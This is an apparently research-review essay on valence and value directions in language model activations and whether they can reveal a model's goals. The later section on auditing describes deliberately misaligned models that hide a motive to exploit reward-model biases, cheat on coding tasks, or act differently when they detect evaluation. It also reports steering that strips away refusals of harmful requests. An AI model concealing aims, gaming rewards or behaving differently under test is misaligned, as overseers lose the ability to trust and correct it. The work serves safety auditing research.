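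When the Center for AI Safety scored kinds of conversation, the order of the scores was more reliable than whether each score was positive or negative. If the true zero were half a point lower, tedious tasks would score +0.17 instead of −0.33 and count as mildly good, though the model would still prefer coding to them.

The zero point also affects whether a model seems averse to losses. In people, loss aversion means that losing an amount matters more than gaining the same amount. A simple model of loss aversion counts each point above a reference level once and each point below it twice. Suppose an agent that values points this way chooses between a certain 5 points and an even chance of 0 or 10.

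| Reference level | Value of a certain 5 | Value of 0 or 10 at even odds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | (0 + 10)/2 = 5 | Either |
| 5 | 0 | (−10 + 5)/2 = −2.5 | The certain 5 |

The agent is equally averse to losses in both rows, but this shows in its choice only when the reference level is 5. An agent could also prefer the certain 5 because each extra point matters less to it than the last, even if it gives losses no extra weight. A language model could also copy cautious choices from human writing, so loss-averse behaviour alone would not show that it codes good and bad differently internally.

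The reference level may also move with the context. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found that models learning from rewards in a prompt tend to value an outcome relative to the alternatives, as people often do. Five points could then count as good when the other option gives one point and bad when it gives nine. An experimenter who measured good and bad outcomes in different contexts might mistake a change in the reference level for a difference in how strongly the model represents them.

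A system's behaviour can show where its zero point lies if the system can stop what it is doing. If stopping is worth 0, an agent should continue when each further step is worth +1 and stop when each is worth −1. Butlin starts from the idea that valenced experiences represent things as "to-be-obtained or to-be-avoided", which also suggests putting zero where pursuit turns into avoidance. A language model that can end a conversation has this kind of choice, but it may have been trained on when ending one is appropriate, so stopping need not be worth 0 to it.

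Research on how vigorously animals act suggests another way to find zero, from speed. If an action takes time t, acting faster costs more effort, say a/t, while acting slowly delays other rewards. With an average reward of ρ per unit of time, the delay costs ρt. The total cost, a/t + ρt, is lowest when

t = √(a/ρ)

An agent should therefore hurry more when its average reward is higher. If the average is zero or negative, hurrying gains it nothing, and the formula gives no finite best time. The point at which an agent stops hurrying would then mark zero without anyone defining it in advance. For a language model, the closest equivalent to time is probably the number of tokens or turns it uses. But developers also train models to be brief or thorough, so an experimenter would have to vary the rewards within one kind of task and check whether the model's pace changed with them.

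## Is there one scale of good and bad, or several?

Researchers have found directions that track how well an attempt is going, which task a model will choose, whether a passage is pleasant, and whether a move in a maze led to reward or punishment. These directions could all measure one scale. If so, a model considering an appealing task would be in much the same internal state as a model whose proof is going well. They could also measure separate things that tend to rise and fall together, like height and weight in people.

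Most of these directions come from different models, so they cannot be compared directly. The 500th coordinate of an activation in Qwen is unrelated to the 500th coordinate in Gemma. The same problem can arise between layers of a single model. In Qwen3-8B, Jiang and colleagues found that the value axis before about layer 13 is nearly perpendicular to the value axis in later layers.

### Comparing two directions

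Researchers usually compare two directions within one layer of one model by their cosine similarity. In a space with d dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and the size of their cosine is typically about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 is about 13 times as large, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

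The overlap is still small. If activations varied equally in every direction, scores along the two directions would have a correlation of 0.2, so each would account for only 4% (0.2²) of the variation in the other.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so directions calculated from them tend to overlap more than random directions do. Directions for unrelated concepts, such as large versus small, are therefore a fairer baseline than random ones. A comparison also needs an upper limit, because measuring the same thing twice rarely gives a cosine of 1. Gilg and colleagues refitted Gemma's preference vector five times, each time leaving out one of the five sources of tasks. The cosines with the original vector ranged from 0.71 to 0.96.

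Two directions can also have a low cosine and still rank inputs in nearly the same order. If two coordinates of an activation always rise and fall together, a direction along the first and a direction along the second have a cosine of 0 but rank every input identically. Something similar may explain a result from Gilg and colleagues, who trained probes on seven personas. The probes had an average cosine of only 0.09 with one another, yet each predicted the other personas' preferences moderately well. Experimenters therefore need to compare the probes' scores as well as their directions.

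### From sentiment to valence

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) brought the idea of a single direction for good and bad to prominence in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They studied small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, using short film reviews whose adjectives were all positive or all negative. Five methods of finding a sentiment direction in GPT-2 gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. Scores along the direction also depended on context. In a phrase such as "you never fail", the word "fail" scored negative in the first layers and positive in later ones.

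Removing the direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying real film reviews. Removing it only at commas eliminated 36%, because the model had gathered the sentiment of the preceding words there.

Later work found that a single direction misses much of the difference between positive and negative text. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. They wrote each version for four tones and four audiences, then subtracted the activations for the negative text from those for the positive text. The average differences for tone and for audience lined up closely with a shared sentiment direction in Llama, Mistral and Gemma (median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98). But that direction accounted for only 17 to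 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference.

Both results can be true because averaging removes whatever the individual differences don't share. Suppose each difference is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and its own randomly oriented vector of length 2. The shared vector supplies 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the squared length. Averaging 100 differences mostly cancels the random vectors, leaving a remainder of length about 0.2, so the average has a cosine of about 0.98 with the shared direction. Most of the directions in this field are differences between averages, so they make good and bad look more one-dimensional than they are in any particular text.

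Some of what Du and colleagues found outside the shared direction reflects style. When they steered Llama along the parts related to tone, its writing changed in formality or enthusiasm, but 98.7% of outputs kept the sentiment requested in the prompt.

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) looked for the same kind of direction in many models. For each model, Radwan averaged the activations over about 50 short texts for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Removing this direction lowered accuracy at classifying sentiment by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and by 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B, which left Qwen at chance. Removing random directions lowered it by less than 1 point. Steering along the direction worked in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen or Gemma.

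Radwan used similar methods on programs that process images, sounds and recordings of brain activity, and calls the result one classifier for those three kinds of input and text. This classifier has only a slope and a constant, which Radwan fitted to text and then applied to each program's own valence score. Radwan measured success by AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, and the classifier can only keep or reverse that ranking. The transfer therefore shows that each program's own direction ranks its inputs well, but not that the directions have anything else in common.

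*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a similar search for a valence direction in 14 language models. In Mistral-7B and all six sizes of Qwen3, the direction closely matched a reference based on human behaviour. The match was weaker in Llama 4 and Gemma. The search found nothing in three older small models, one of them from the Pythia family, in which Tigges and colleagues had found a sentiment direction. The method also produced a working direction for 20 other concepts, so finding one for valence doesn't show that valence is special.

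Based on these studies, many models probably learn to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant text, but the studies don't establish whether a single model uses the same scale for pleasant text, appealing tasks and successful attempts.

### One axis for "good" and "true"

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the most ambitious case for a single scale. Lu, Song and Wang asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and recorded its activations just before it answered. At each layer, they found the main dimension along which the activations varied. At layer 28 of 48, this dimension accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated with the model's decision at 0.89.

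Steering along the axis changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines. It also affected choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model judged whether words were positive or negative, scores on the axis correlated at 0.964 with those on a separate valence axis. When it judged claims such as "'a' comes before 'b'", scores on the axis correlated at 0.995 with those on a separate truth axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that one axis, which they call the valence-assent axis, represents both what is good and what the model accepts as true. They found a similar axis in all eight models they tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

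Steering along the axis also affected the model's reasoning. When the researchers steered against the correct answer, the model often invented a premise to support the wrong answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that *i* comes before *h*. On a question about toads and frogs, it emphasised their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". Stronger steering made coherent but false arguments more likely in all eight models.

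The high correlations are weaker evidence for one scale than they seem. Suppose true statements score about +10 and false ones about −10 on each of two directions, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The two sets of scores then have a correlation of 100/101, or 0.99, even if the directions are at right angles. Any two directions that each cleanly separate true statements from false ones will produce a similarly high correlation.

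The axis may also represent agreement rather than goodness. Lu and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model was about to reply "support" or "oppose" in one task and "right" or "wrong" in another. A model could evaluate goodness and truth separately in earlier layers, then convert both results into the same signal for a favourable answer. The effect on word choice is harder to explain this way, although people also say "correct" to agree.

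Reversed questions, which helped with the value axis, would also help show whether this axis represents goodness or agreement. When the model is asked whether a headline is *negative*, steering upwards should produce more "no" answers if the axis represents goodness, and more "yes" answers if it represents agreement.

### Preference, truth and progress

The preference vector also scores true and false statements differently, although Gilg and colleagues fitted it only to choices between tasks. They used it to score 500 true and 500 false statements that the models could reliably tell apart. The average scores of the two groups differed by about 1.9 within-group standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, comparing the scores of a random true statement and a random false one would identify the true one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82%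 in Qwen.

This might mean that the vector represents good in a broad sense that includes truth. But one version of the test asked the model to *say* each statement, and an honest assistant may prefer saying true things. This would also explain why the gap reversed, to −1.84, when the prompt made Gemma a compulsive liar.

Alternatively, the vector could be a mixture of signals. Gemma's least preferred tasks include a request for supplements that a seller could falsely market as reversing ageing. A probe trained on such tasks could learn a separate signal for falsehood because it helps predict Gemma's preferences. The probe on the text encoder separated true statements from false ones about as well, so the truth result alone is poor evidence of a broad evaluation inside Gemma. To test for a mixture, an experimenter could find a truth direction from unrelated statements, remove it, and check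 whether the preference vector still predicts choices between honest tasks.

Even preference may involve more than one direction. After Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, they found a second direction that predicted preferences under other personas almost as well, with a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the original vector.

The clearest separation so far is between progress and desirability in Qwen3-8B. Steering an option along the boundary axis makes the model choose it more often, but steering it along the value axis does not. The two axes also changed differently in ten models that Jiang and colleagues trained to prefer particular words. After training, the boundary axis ranked the preferred word highest more often in both the user's prompt and the assistant's reply, while the value axis did so only in the reply.

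The two signals still affect each other. Jiang and colleagues asked models trained this way to use their preferred word in function and variable names. The models then wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they do when steered towards high value. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer code when they had to use it, and neutral words made little difference. Using a preferred word seems to have made the models more confident in their code, even though the word had no effect on the code's quality. Either a single scale or two connected scales would explain this.

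### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions with two dimensions, valence and arousal (how activated or calm someone is). Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is low. A direction meant to capture good and bad can easily include some arousal, even though arousal isn't another scale of good and bad.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues calculated vectors for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In Llama, the main dimension of variation correlated with valence at r = 0.89, but no single dimension correlated with arousal above 0.54. Combining several dimensions raised these correlations to 0.97 and 0.87, though high correlations are easy to get when fitting only 27 emotions. A test on 44,728 words that people had rated is more informative. Scores on the valence axis correlated with the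 ratings at 0.71, and scores on the arousal axis at only 0.23.

*Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) also found valence easier to recover than arousal. For French and Spanish words, the models' activations predicted the ratings of the English translations better than they predicted native speakers' ratings of the original words, which suggests that the valence signal is partly based on English.

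The researchers forced the valence and arousal axes to be at right angles, so the angle between them isn't evidence that the two are separate. The steering results are better evidence. Steering along the arousal axis made Llama's writing more or less intense but hardly changed how positive it was. However, steering towards either pleasant or unpleasant made the writing more intense.

Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate on one set of harmless requests from 20% to 86%, and raising it cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering arousal affects refusal by changing the probability of words such as "sorry" and "sure". Steering along Han and colleagues' functional welfare axis also changes refusal. If their punishment vector contains some low arousal, part of its effect on refusal could come from arousal rather than from a representation of good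 and bad. A simple check would be to measure the cosine between the punishment vector and the arousal direction in one model.

### Good deeds, good sentences and expensive watches

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) come closest to testing whether different kinds of good share a scale. They built separate directions in the same models for moral goodness, correct grammar and price, and tested whether changing one affected judgements of the others.

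Their sentences varied each kind of good independently. One set described 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, each written with different numbers of grammatical errors. Another set placed the same actions near a cheap or expensive object, such as a watch. People distinguished the kinds of good, and their ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05.

Several open models did not keep moral judgments separate from other ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral and grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.46. The model rated "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no errors. Its price estimates correlated much more strongly with the morality of the action (0.73) than with the real price. Bad grammar and low prices, in turn, hardly affected moral ratings.

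Disrupting the moral direction made the model's moral ratings less accurate but its price and grammar ratings more accurate. For price, the correlation with the truth rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. If the model had only one scale, all three kinds of rating should have become less accurate. The result suggests that the model has separate information about price and grammar, and that moral information interferes with it.

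However, Cho and colleagues reversed the signal rather than removing it, because removal had no reliable effect. They subtracted twice the amount that would remove it, which turns a score of +3 into −3. A complete reversal should have made immoral sentences seem *better* written, which would also be an error. The improvement may therefore mean that reversing the signal at one layer only partly cancelled the moral information in the rest of the model. The study also covers only judgements about the content of sentences, so it doesn't show how a model's own progress or preferences fit in.

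### An experiment to decide between them

A more decisive experiment would find all of these directions in one model and compare them. No published study appears to have done this, but some of the comparisons need little new work. Researchers have already built the value axis, Radwan's valence direction, and the valence and arousal axes in Qwen3-8B. Gemma-3-27B has both the preference vector and the valence vector that Berg and Kaiser used in their experiment with zones.

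The experimenter would extract each direction twice at the same layers, once from each half of the data. The cosine similarity between the two results would show how similar two measurements of the same direction can be. The experimenter should then compare the scores on cases where the directions are likely to disagree, such as a successful attempt at a task the model tends to avoid, or a true statement about something sad.

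The next step would be to remove each direction in turn and measure every behaviour, including backtracking, choices between tasks, choices between zones and judgements of truth. Removing a direction is informative only if it abolishes that direction's own effects. Gemma's choices hardly changed without its preference vector, so it would mean very little if they also hardly changed without the value axis.

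Splitting a direction avoids some of this difficulty. If directions a and b have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2, then

b = 0.2a + 0.98c

where c has length 1 and is at right angles to a. The experimenter can steer with 0.2a and with 0.98c separately. If b affects choices only because it overlaps with a, the small first part should produce nearly the whole effect.

| What the model has | Cosines between directions | Removing one direction | Steering with the part that two directions don't share |
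|---|---|---|---|
| One scale | Near those between two halves of the data | Weakens the effects of all of them | Has little effect |
| Separate scales | Near those for unrelated concepts | Weakens only its own effects | Works almost as well as the whole direction |
| Separate scales that feed a common signal for the answer | Low in middle layers, higher just before the answer | Weakens its own effects in middle layers, and all of them later | Works in middle layers but not later |

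The last possibility fits the existing results best. It would explain why Lu and colleagues found a single axis just before the model answered, and why Jiang and colleagues could steer confidence without changing what the model chose. It also means a comparison at only one layer could support either side, depending on the layer.

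## Can these representations reveal a model's goals?

Researchers usually infer a model's goals from its behavior or its answers to questions. Both can mislead them, because a model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test, and its answers about its goals may be false. Internal ratings could provide separate evidence. If a model internally rates outcomes as better or worse, an auditor could present many outcomes and record which ones score highest, without relying on the model's answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest using the value axis this way. They also propose testing whether models trained to be misaligned assign higher value to misaligned actions.

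However, a value estimate is different from a goal, which is what a system is trying to bring about. The estimate depends on the goal, but also on the situation and on what the system expects to happen next.

### From value to goal

An action's value includes both its immediate reward and the later rewards it makes possible, so a high value can mean that the agent wants something or only that it is useful. Suppose an agent wants only to open a chest, and opening it is worth 1. The agent has a 20% chance of succeeding without a key and a 90% chance with one. If we ignore discounting, picking up a key raises the value of the agent's situation from 0.2 to 0.9, even though the agent gets no reward for the key itself. An auditor could tell from these values that the agent rates having a key highly, but not whether it wants keys or what they open.

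Training can also teach an agent to pursue something useful as an end in itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded it only for opening chests. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

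Different goals can also produce identical values. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor where a coin always lies at the exit. Reaching its goal is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a position n steps from the goal has a value of 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. The table compares an agent that wants the coin with one that wants to reach the exit.

| Situation | Value if it wants the coin | Value if it wants the exit |
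|---|---|---|
| Training: coin and exit four steps away | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Training: coin and exit two steps away | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Test: coin two steps to the left, exit four steps to the right | 0.90 (goes left) | 0.73 (goes right) |
| Test: no coin, exit four steps away | 0 | 0.73 |

Both agents earn full reward in training, so the reward can't favour one goal over the other. An auditor who reads values only in corridors like the training ones can't tell the two agents apart either, even if the readings are perfect.

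Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. They trained the agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Counting the coins it collected would not have revealed this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, so the trained agent was probably touching coins on its way past.

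Langosco and colleagues also read the agent's values directly, because their training method included a critic. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference, which is good evidence that the critic had not learned to value the coin. The estimates peaked when the agent was touching the end wall, as they would if the wall were its goal, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

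The critic's values therefore ruled out one goal but suggested the wrong alternative. The critic doesn't choose the actor's moves, so the two can learn different things. A value signal in a language model could mislead an auditor in the same way unless the model uses that signal to choose its actions.

The best way to tell which of two goals a model has is to test it where those goals favor different outcomes. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level later collected coins wherever they were. An auditor can similarly construct cases in which two possible goals conflict and check which goal the ratings match.

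This works only if the auditor thinks of the right alternatives. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. An auditor who had tested only different positions for the yellow line would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the line, and missed that colour mattered more than shape.

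### Changing what a maze-solving network seeks

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside another of these agents. The agent controlled a mouse and was trained with a reward for reaching cheese, which was always in the top-right region of a maze. When the researchers then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right.

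In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network, though small, pursues several goals depending on context.

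About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers covering the maze. By inspecting these channels, the researchers found 11 that tracked the cheese's position. They tested these 11 by replacing their activations with ones from a different maze. In 40% of cases where the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, this changed the network's preferred move at the point where the routes diverged, compared with only 11% of cases where the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, though this didn't work for every location.

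They also calculated a "cheese vector":

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They measured both sets of activations with the mouse at its starting square, then subtracted the difference wherever the mouse went. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. They also calculated a "top-right vector" from two versions of a maze that differed in how close the mouse could get to the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards that corner. The researchers could apply both changes together.

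Each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it avoid the corner. Turner, who supervised the project, could not explain this. One possibility is that the network already registers the cheese fully, so adding the cheese vector has no further effect.

Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The vector may therefore represent "there is cheese here" rather than a desire for cheese, with later layers turning that information into movement. Training a second network to *avoid* cheese would help to distinguish the two. A vector for the cheese's location should look much the same in both networks, whereas one for its value should change sign.

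### Fifty models with a favourite word

The value-axis study comes closer to detecting a goal in a language model. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. They tested each model on 160 new lists by placing each word in the assistant's reply and recording which word in the list scored highest on the value axis. The table also shows results from smaller sets of models.

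| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks the preferred word | 27% | 88% |
| Preferred word scores highest in the assistant's reply | 21% | 36.2% |
| Preferred word scores highest in the user's prompt (10 models) | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Avoided word scores lowest (10 models trained to avoid a word) | 21.9% | 27.3% |

The rise from 21% to 36.2% shows that training affected the axis, even though nothing in DPO refers to it. A single reading is of little use to an auditor, because the highest-scoring word is the wrong one almost two times in three.

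Many readings together are more useful than one. A word that ranks first 21% of the time would do so on about 34 of 160 lists, give or take 5, whereas a word that ranks first 36.2% of the time would do so on about 58. That difference would be easy to notice if all words started at the same rate, but they don't. Jiang and colleagues chose the words for their avoidance test because the original model already ranked them highest. The auditor would therefore need the model from before training to see which words had risen. Even then, the axis would miss some preferences, since the preferred word rose in only 44 of the 50 models.

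The auditor would also need the right word on the list. The simplest test, letting the model choose, identified the preference far better than the axis did. Reading a model's internals is most useful when the model hides its preference, but these models had no reason to hide theirs.

In the most promising test for auditing, Jiang and colleagues put each preferred word into 20 natural sentences in the assistant's voice, with no list and no choice to make. The word's score rose about 25 times as much as the scores of the other 49 words in similar sentences. The ratio is this large partly because the other words' scores changed so little, but the result suggests that an auditor could find traces of a preference in ordinary text without asking the model about it.

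The preferred word could score highly even if the model doesn't have the goal of producing it. Fine-tuning Qwen on school mathematics or science questions raised the axis scores of correct answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but not from a different one, presumably because the model had become more confident or more familiar with that kind of answer. DPO may likewise have trained the models to treat the preferred word as the correct answer in this game, which would fit the earlier evidence that the axis tracks confidence rather than desirability.

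### Political questions and tests

Jiang and colleagues also used the axis when they had no known goal to look for. They took 57,432 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and scored each one at the last token before the reply. The lowest-scoring prompts included "is Taiwan China?" and "is palestine a country?". Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the prompts, and politically sensitive ones were least common in the highest-scoring quarter. A third of the prompts in that quarter were requests to extract information from a text, compared with none in the lowest-scoring quarter.

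The base model showed no such pattern, so post-training probably created it. But Jiang and colleagues seem to have used the same axis for both models, and an axis from the post-trained model may fit the base model badly.

The low scores on Taiwan do not by themselves show a hidden political aim, since a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* also scored among the lowest. Both requests leave open what a good answer would be, unlike a request to extract a number from a document. The researchers interpret the pattern as lower confidence, which is plausible because they built the axis from a game about meeting a definite criterion. The comparison with the base model could still help an auditor find topics where post-training has changed something, but the auditor would need other evidence to show what the change was for.

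The result on evaluation prompts is similarly ambiguous. Other researchers had trained the Llama-Nemotron model on invented documents about Wood Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. They also trained it to write type hints (notes about the kind of data a program expects) when it believed it was being evaluated. Jiang and colleagues gave this model coding questions with a system prompt that mentioned either Wood Labs or ordinary deployment. The Wood Labs prompts scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher, while in the original model there was almost no difference. If the scores follow bell curves, a random Wood Labs prompt would outscore a random deployment prompt about 69% of the time.

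Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that success is more clearly defined in evaluations, where it means writing the type hints. Only the first explanation describes something close to a goal. The result could also reflect familiarity, since the model had repeatedly encountered Wood Labs in training.

### Descriptions instead of scores

A value score is only a number, so an auditor has to choose which outcomes to score and guess what the high-scoring or low-scoring ones have in common. Some newer methods turn activations into words instead.

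Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Before this, the researchers trained both copies on summaries of text, because without that step the descriptions were nonsense. They measured quality by

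variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the mean activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of the information in an activation.

The researchers tested the method on a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model's odd behaviors all came from exploiting known biases in reward models.

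A value axis might show that the model rates recipes with chocolate highly, but not whether it values chocolate for its own sake or as a means to something else. Here chocolate is a means, like the key in the earlier example, because the model adds it expecting a reward model to score the recipe higher. In these audits, sparse autoencoders also identified individual habits but not the motive behind them.

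According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that used the autoencoder but had no access to the model's training data identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of investigations. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The improvement is large, but the agents still failed in most investigations of a model known to have a hidden aim. When agents could search the pre-training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the autoencoder didn't help.

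The model that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it could mention reward-model biases because it had learned about them itself, not because they were present in the activation. An auditor looking for a lead may not care about the source, but a mention is evidence that the motive was active at that moment only if it came from the activation. Some evidence suggests that the activations mattered, since descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

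The descriptions also contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text. They recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

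In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's behaviour by editing a description of its activations. A system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the model almost always gave one although the user had asked for an odd number. They replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with random steering. It was therefore using information about the reward, though it could have treated the reward as an instruction rather than something it wanted. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

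*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, a method that requires less computation. It estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the words a model produces at that point or later, and averages this effect over 1,000 prompts. It then uses the average to convert an activation into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say.

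The researchers applied the lens to the same kind of model with a hidden motive to please reward models. At the start of its replies, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias", even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden motive. The researchers also studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, its top words included "fake" and "secretly", which were almost absent for a clean version.

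These results are clearer than those from the value axis, but they may reflect information a model has learned rather than its goals. In the cheating model, the words had already appeared after training on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The model with the hidden motive was also trained on many documents about reward-model biases. A better comparison would be a model trained on the same documents but never trained to exploit the biases. If "reward" and "bias" were just as common in that model's lists, the words would be evidence of knowledge rather than a goal.

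### Will a reading hold in other situations?

An auditor can test a model in only some of the situations it will meet. An evil persona can reverse how the preference vector ranks harmful and benign requests, so a reassuring result with the helpful assistant may not apply to another character. Gilg and colleagues warn that safety probes in general have this problem. For example, researchers might train a deception probe on one set of characters, while the deception that matters comes from a very different one.

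Fine-tuning may make probes fail worse than prompting does. The assistant's probe missed the preferences of the Qwen model trained to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model such as Gemma may compress different characters' preferences into shared directions, while a larger one keeps them separate. If so, probes could transfer between characters least well in the models auditors most need to understand. The only evidence so far is two negative results on one larger model, which also differs from Gemma in design.

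A measure of a model's preferences can be accurate even if its readings change with the persona. If the evil character really does choose harmful tasks, the readings should reverse. An auditor could therefore test many characters and situations and report the aims found in each. The partial transfer between prompted characters should make this easier.

This doesn't help with an aim that appears only in circumstances the auditor never creates. The Jacobian lens detected the motive to please reward models even on unrelated questions, which is encouraging. But it found signs of deception in the cheating model only on coding prompts, and its developers caution that it may miss well-practised misbehaviour entirely.

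Steering has a different weakness as evidence of a goal. When researchers raised one number in the maze network, the mouse often went to a square with no cheese, because they had given it a new destination rather than found one it already had. Similarly, the preference vector's strong effect on Gemma's choice of task shows how much the researchers could control that choice, but not whether Gemma would pursue the same kind of task later or make any effort to get it. Zhou and Ackerman's writing contests are a reason for caution, since models generally did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly.

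Steering can still support a claim about a model's goal when other evidence supports the same claim. If the goal is stable, the model should rate it highly across different wordings and situations, and should give up other things to achieve it. Its ratings of things that help achieve the goal should also depend on whether they still help. For example, an agent that wants keys only to open chests should lose interest in keys when no chests are left, whereas an agent that wants the keys themselves should not.

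To apply this test to the model with the hidden motive, an auditor could measure how highly the model rates a recipe with chocolate, give it convincing evidence that reward models no longer score chocolate higher, and then measure again. If the rating fell, the model probably valued chocolate as a way to get a higher score from the reward model. If the rating stayed high, training may have left the model with a habit or a liking for chocolate itself. No published study appears to have tried this with a value axis.
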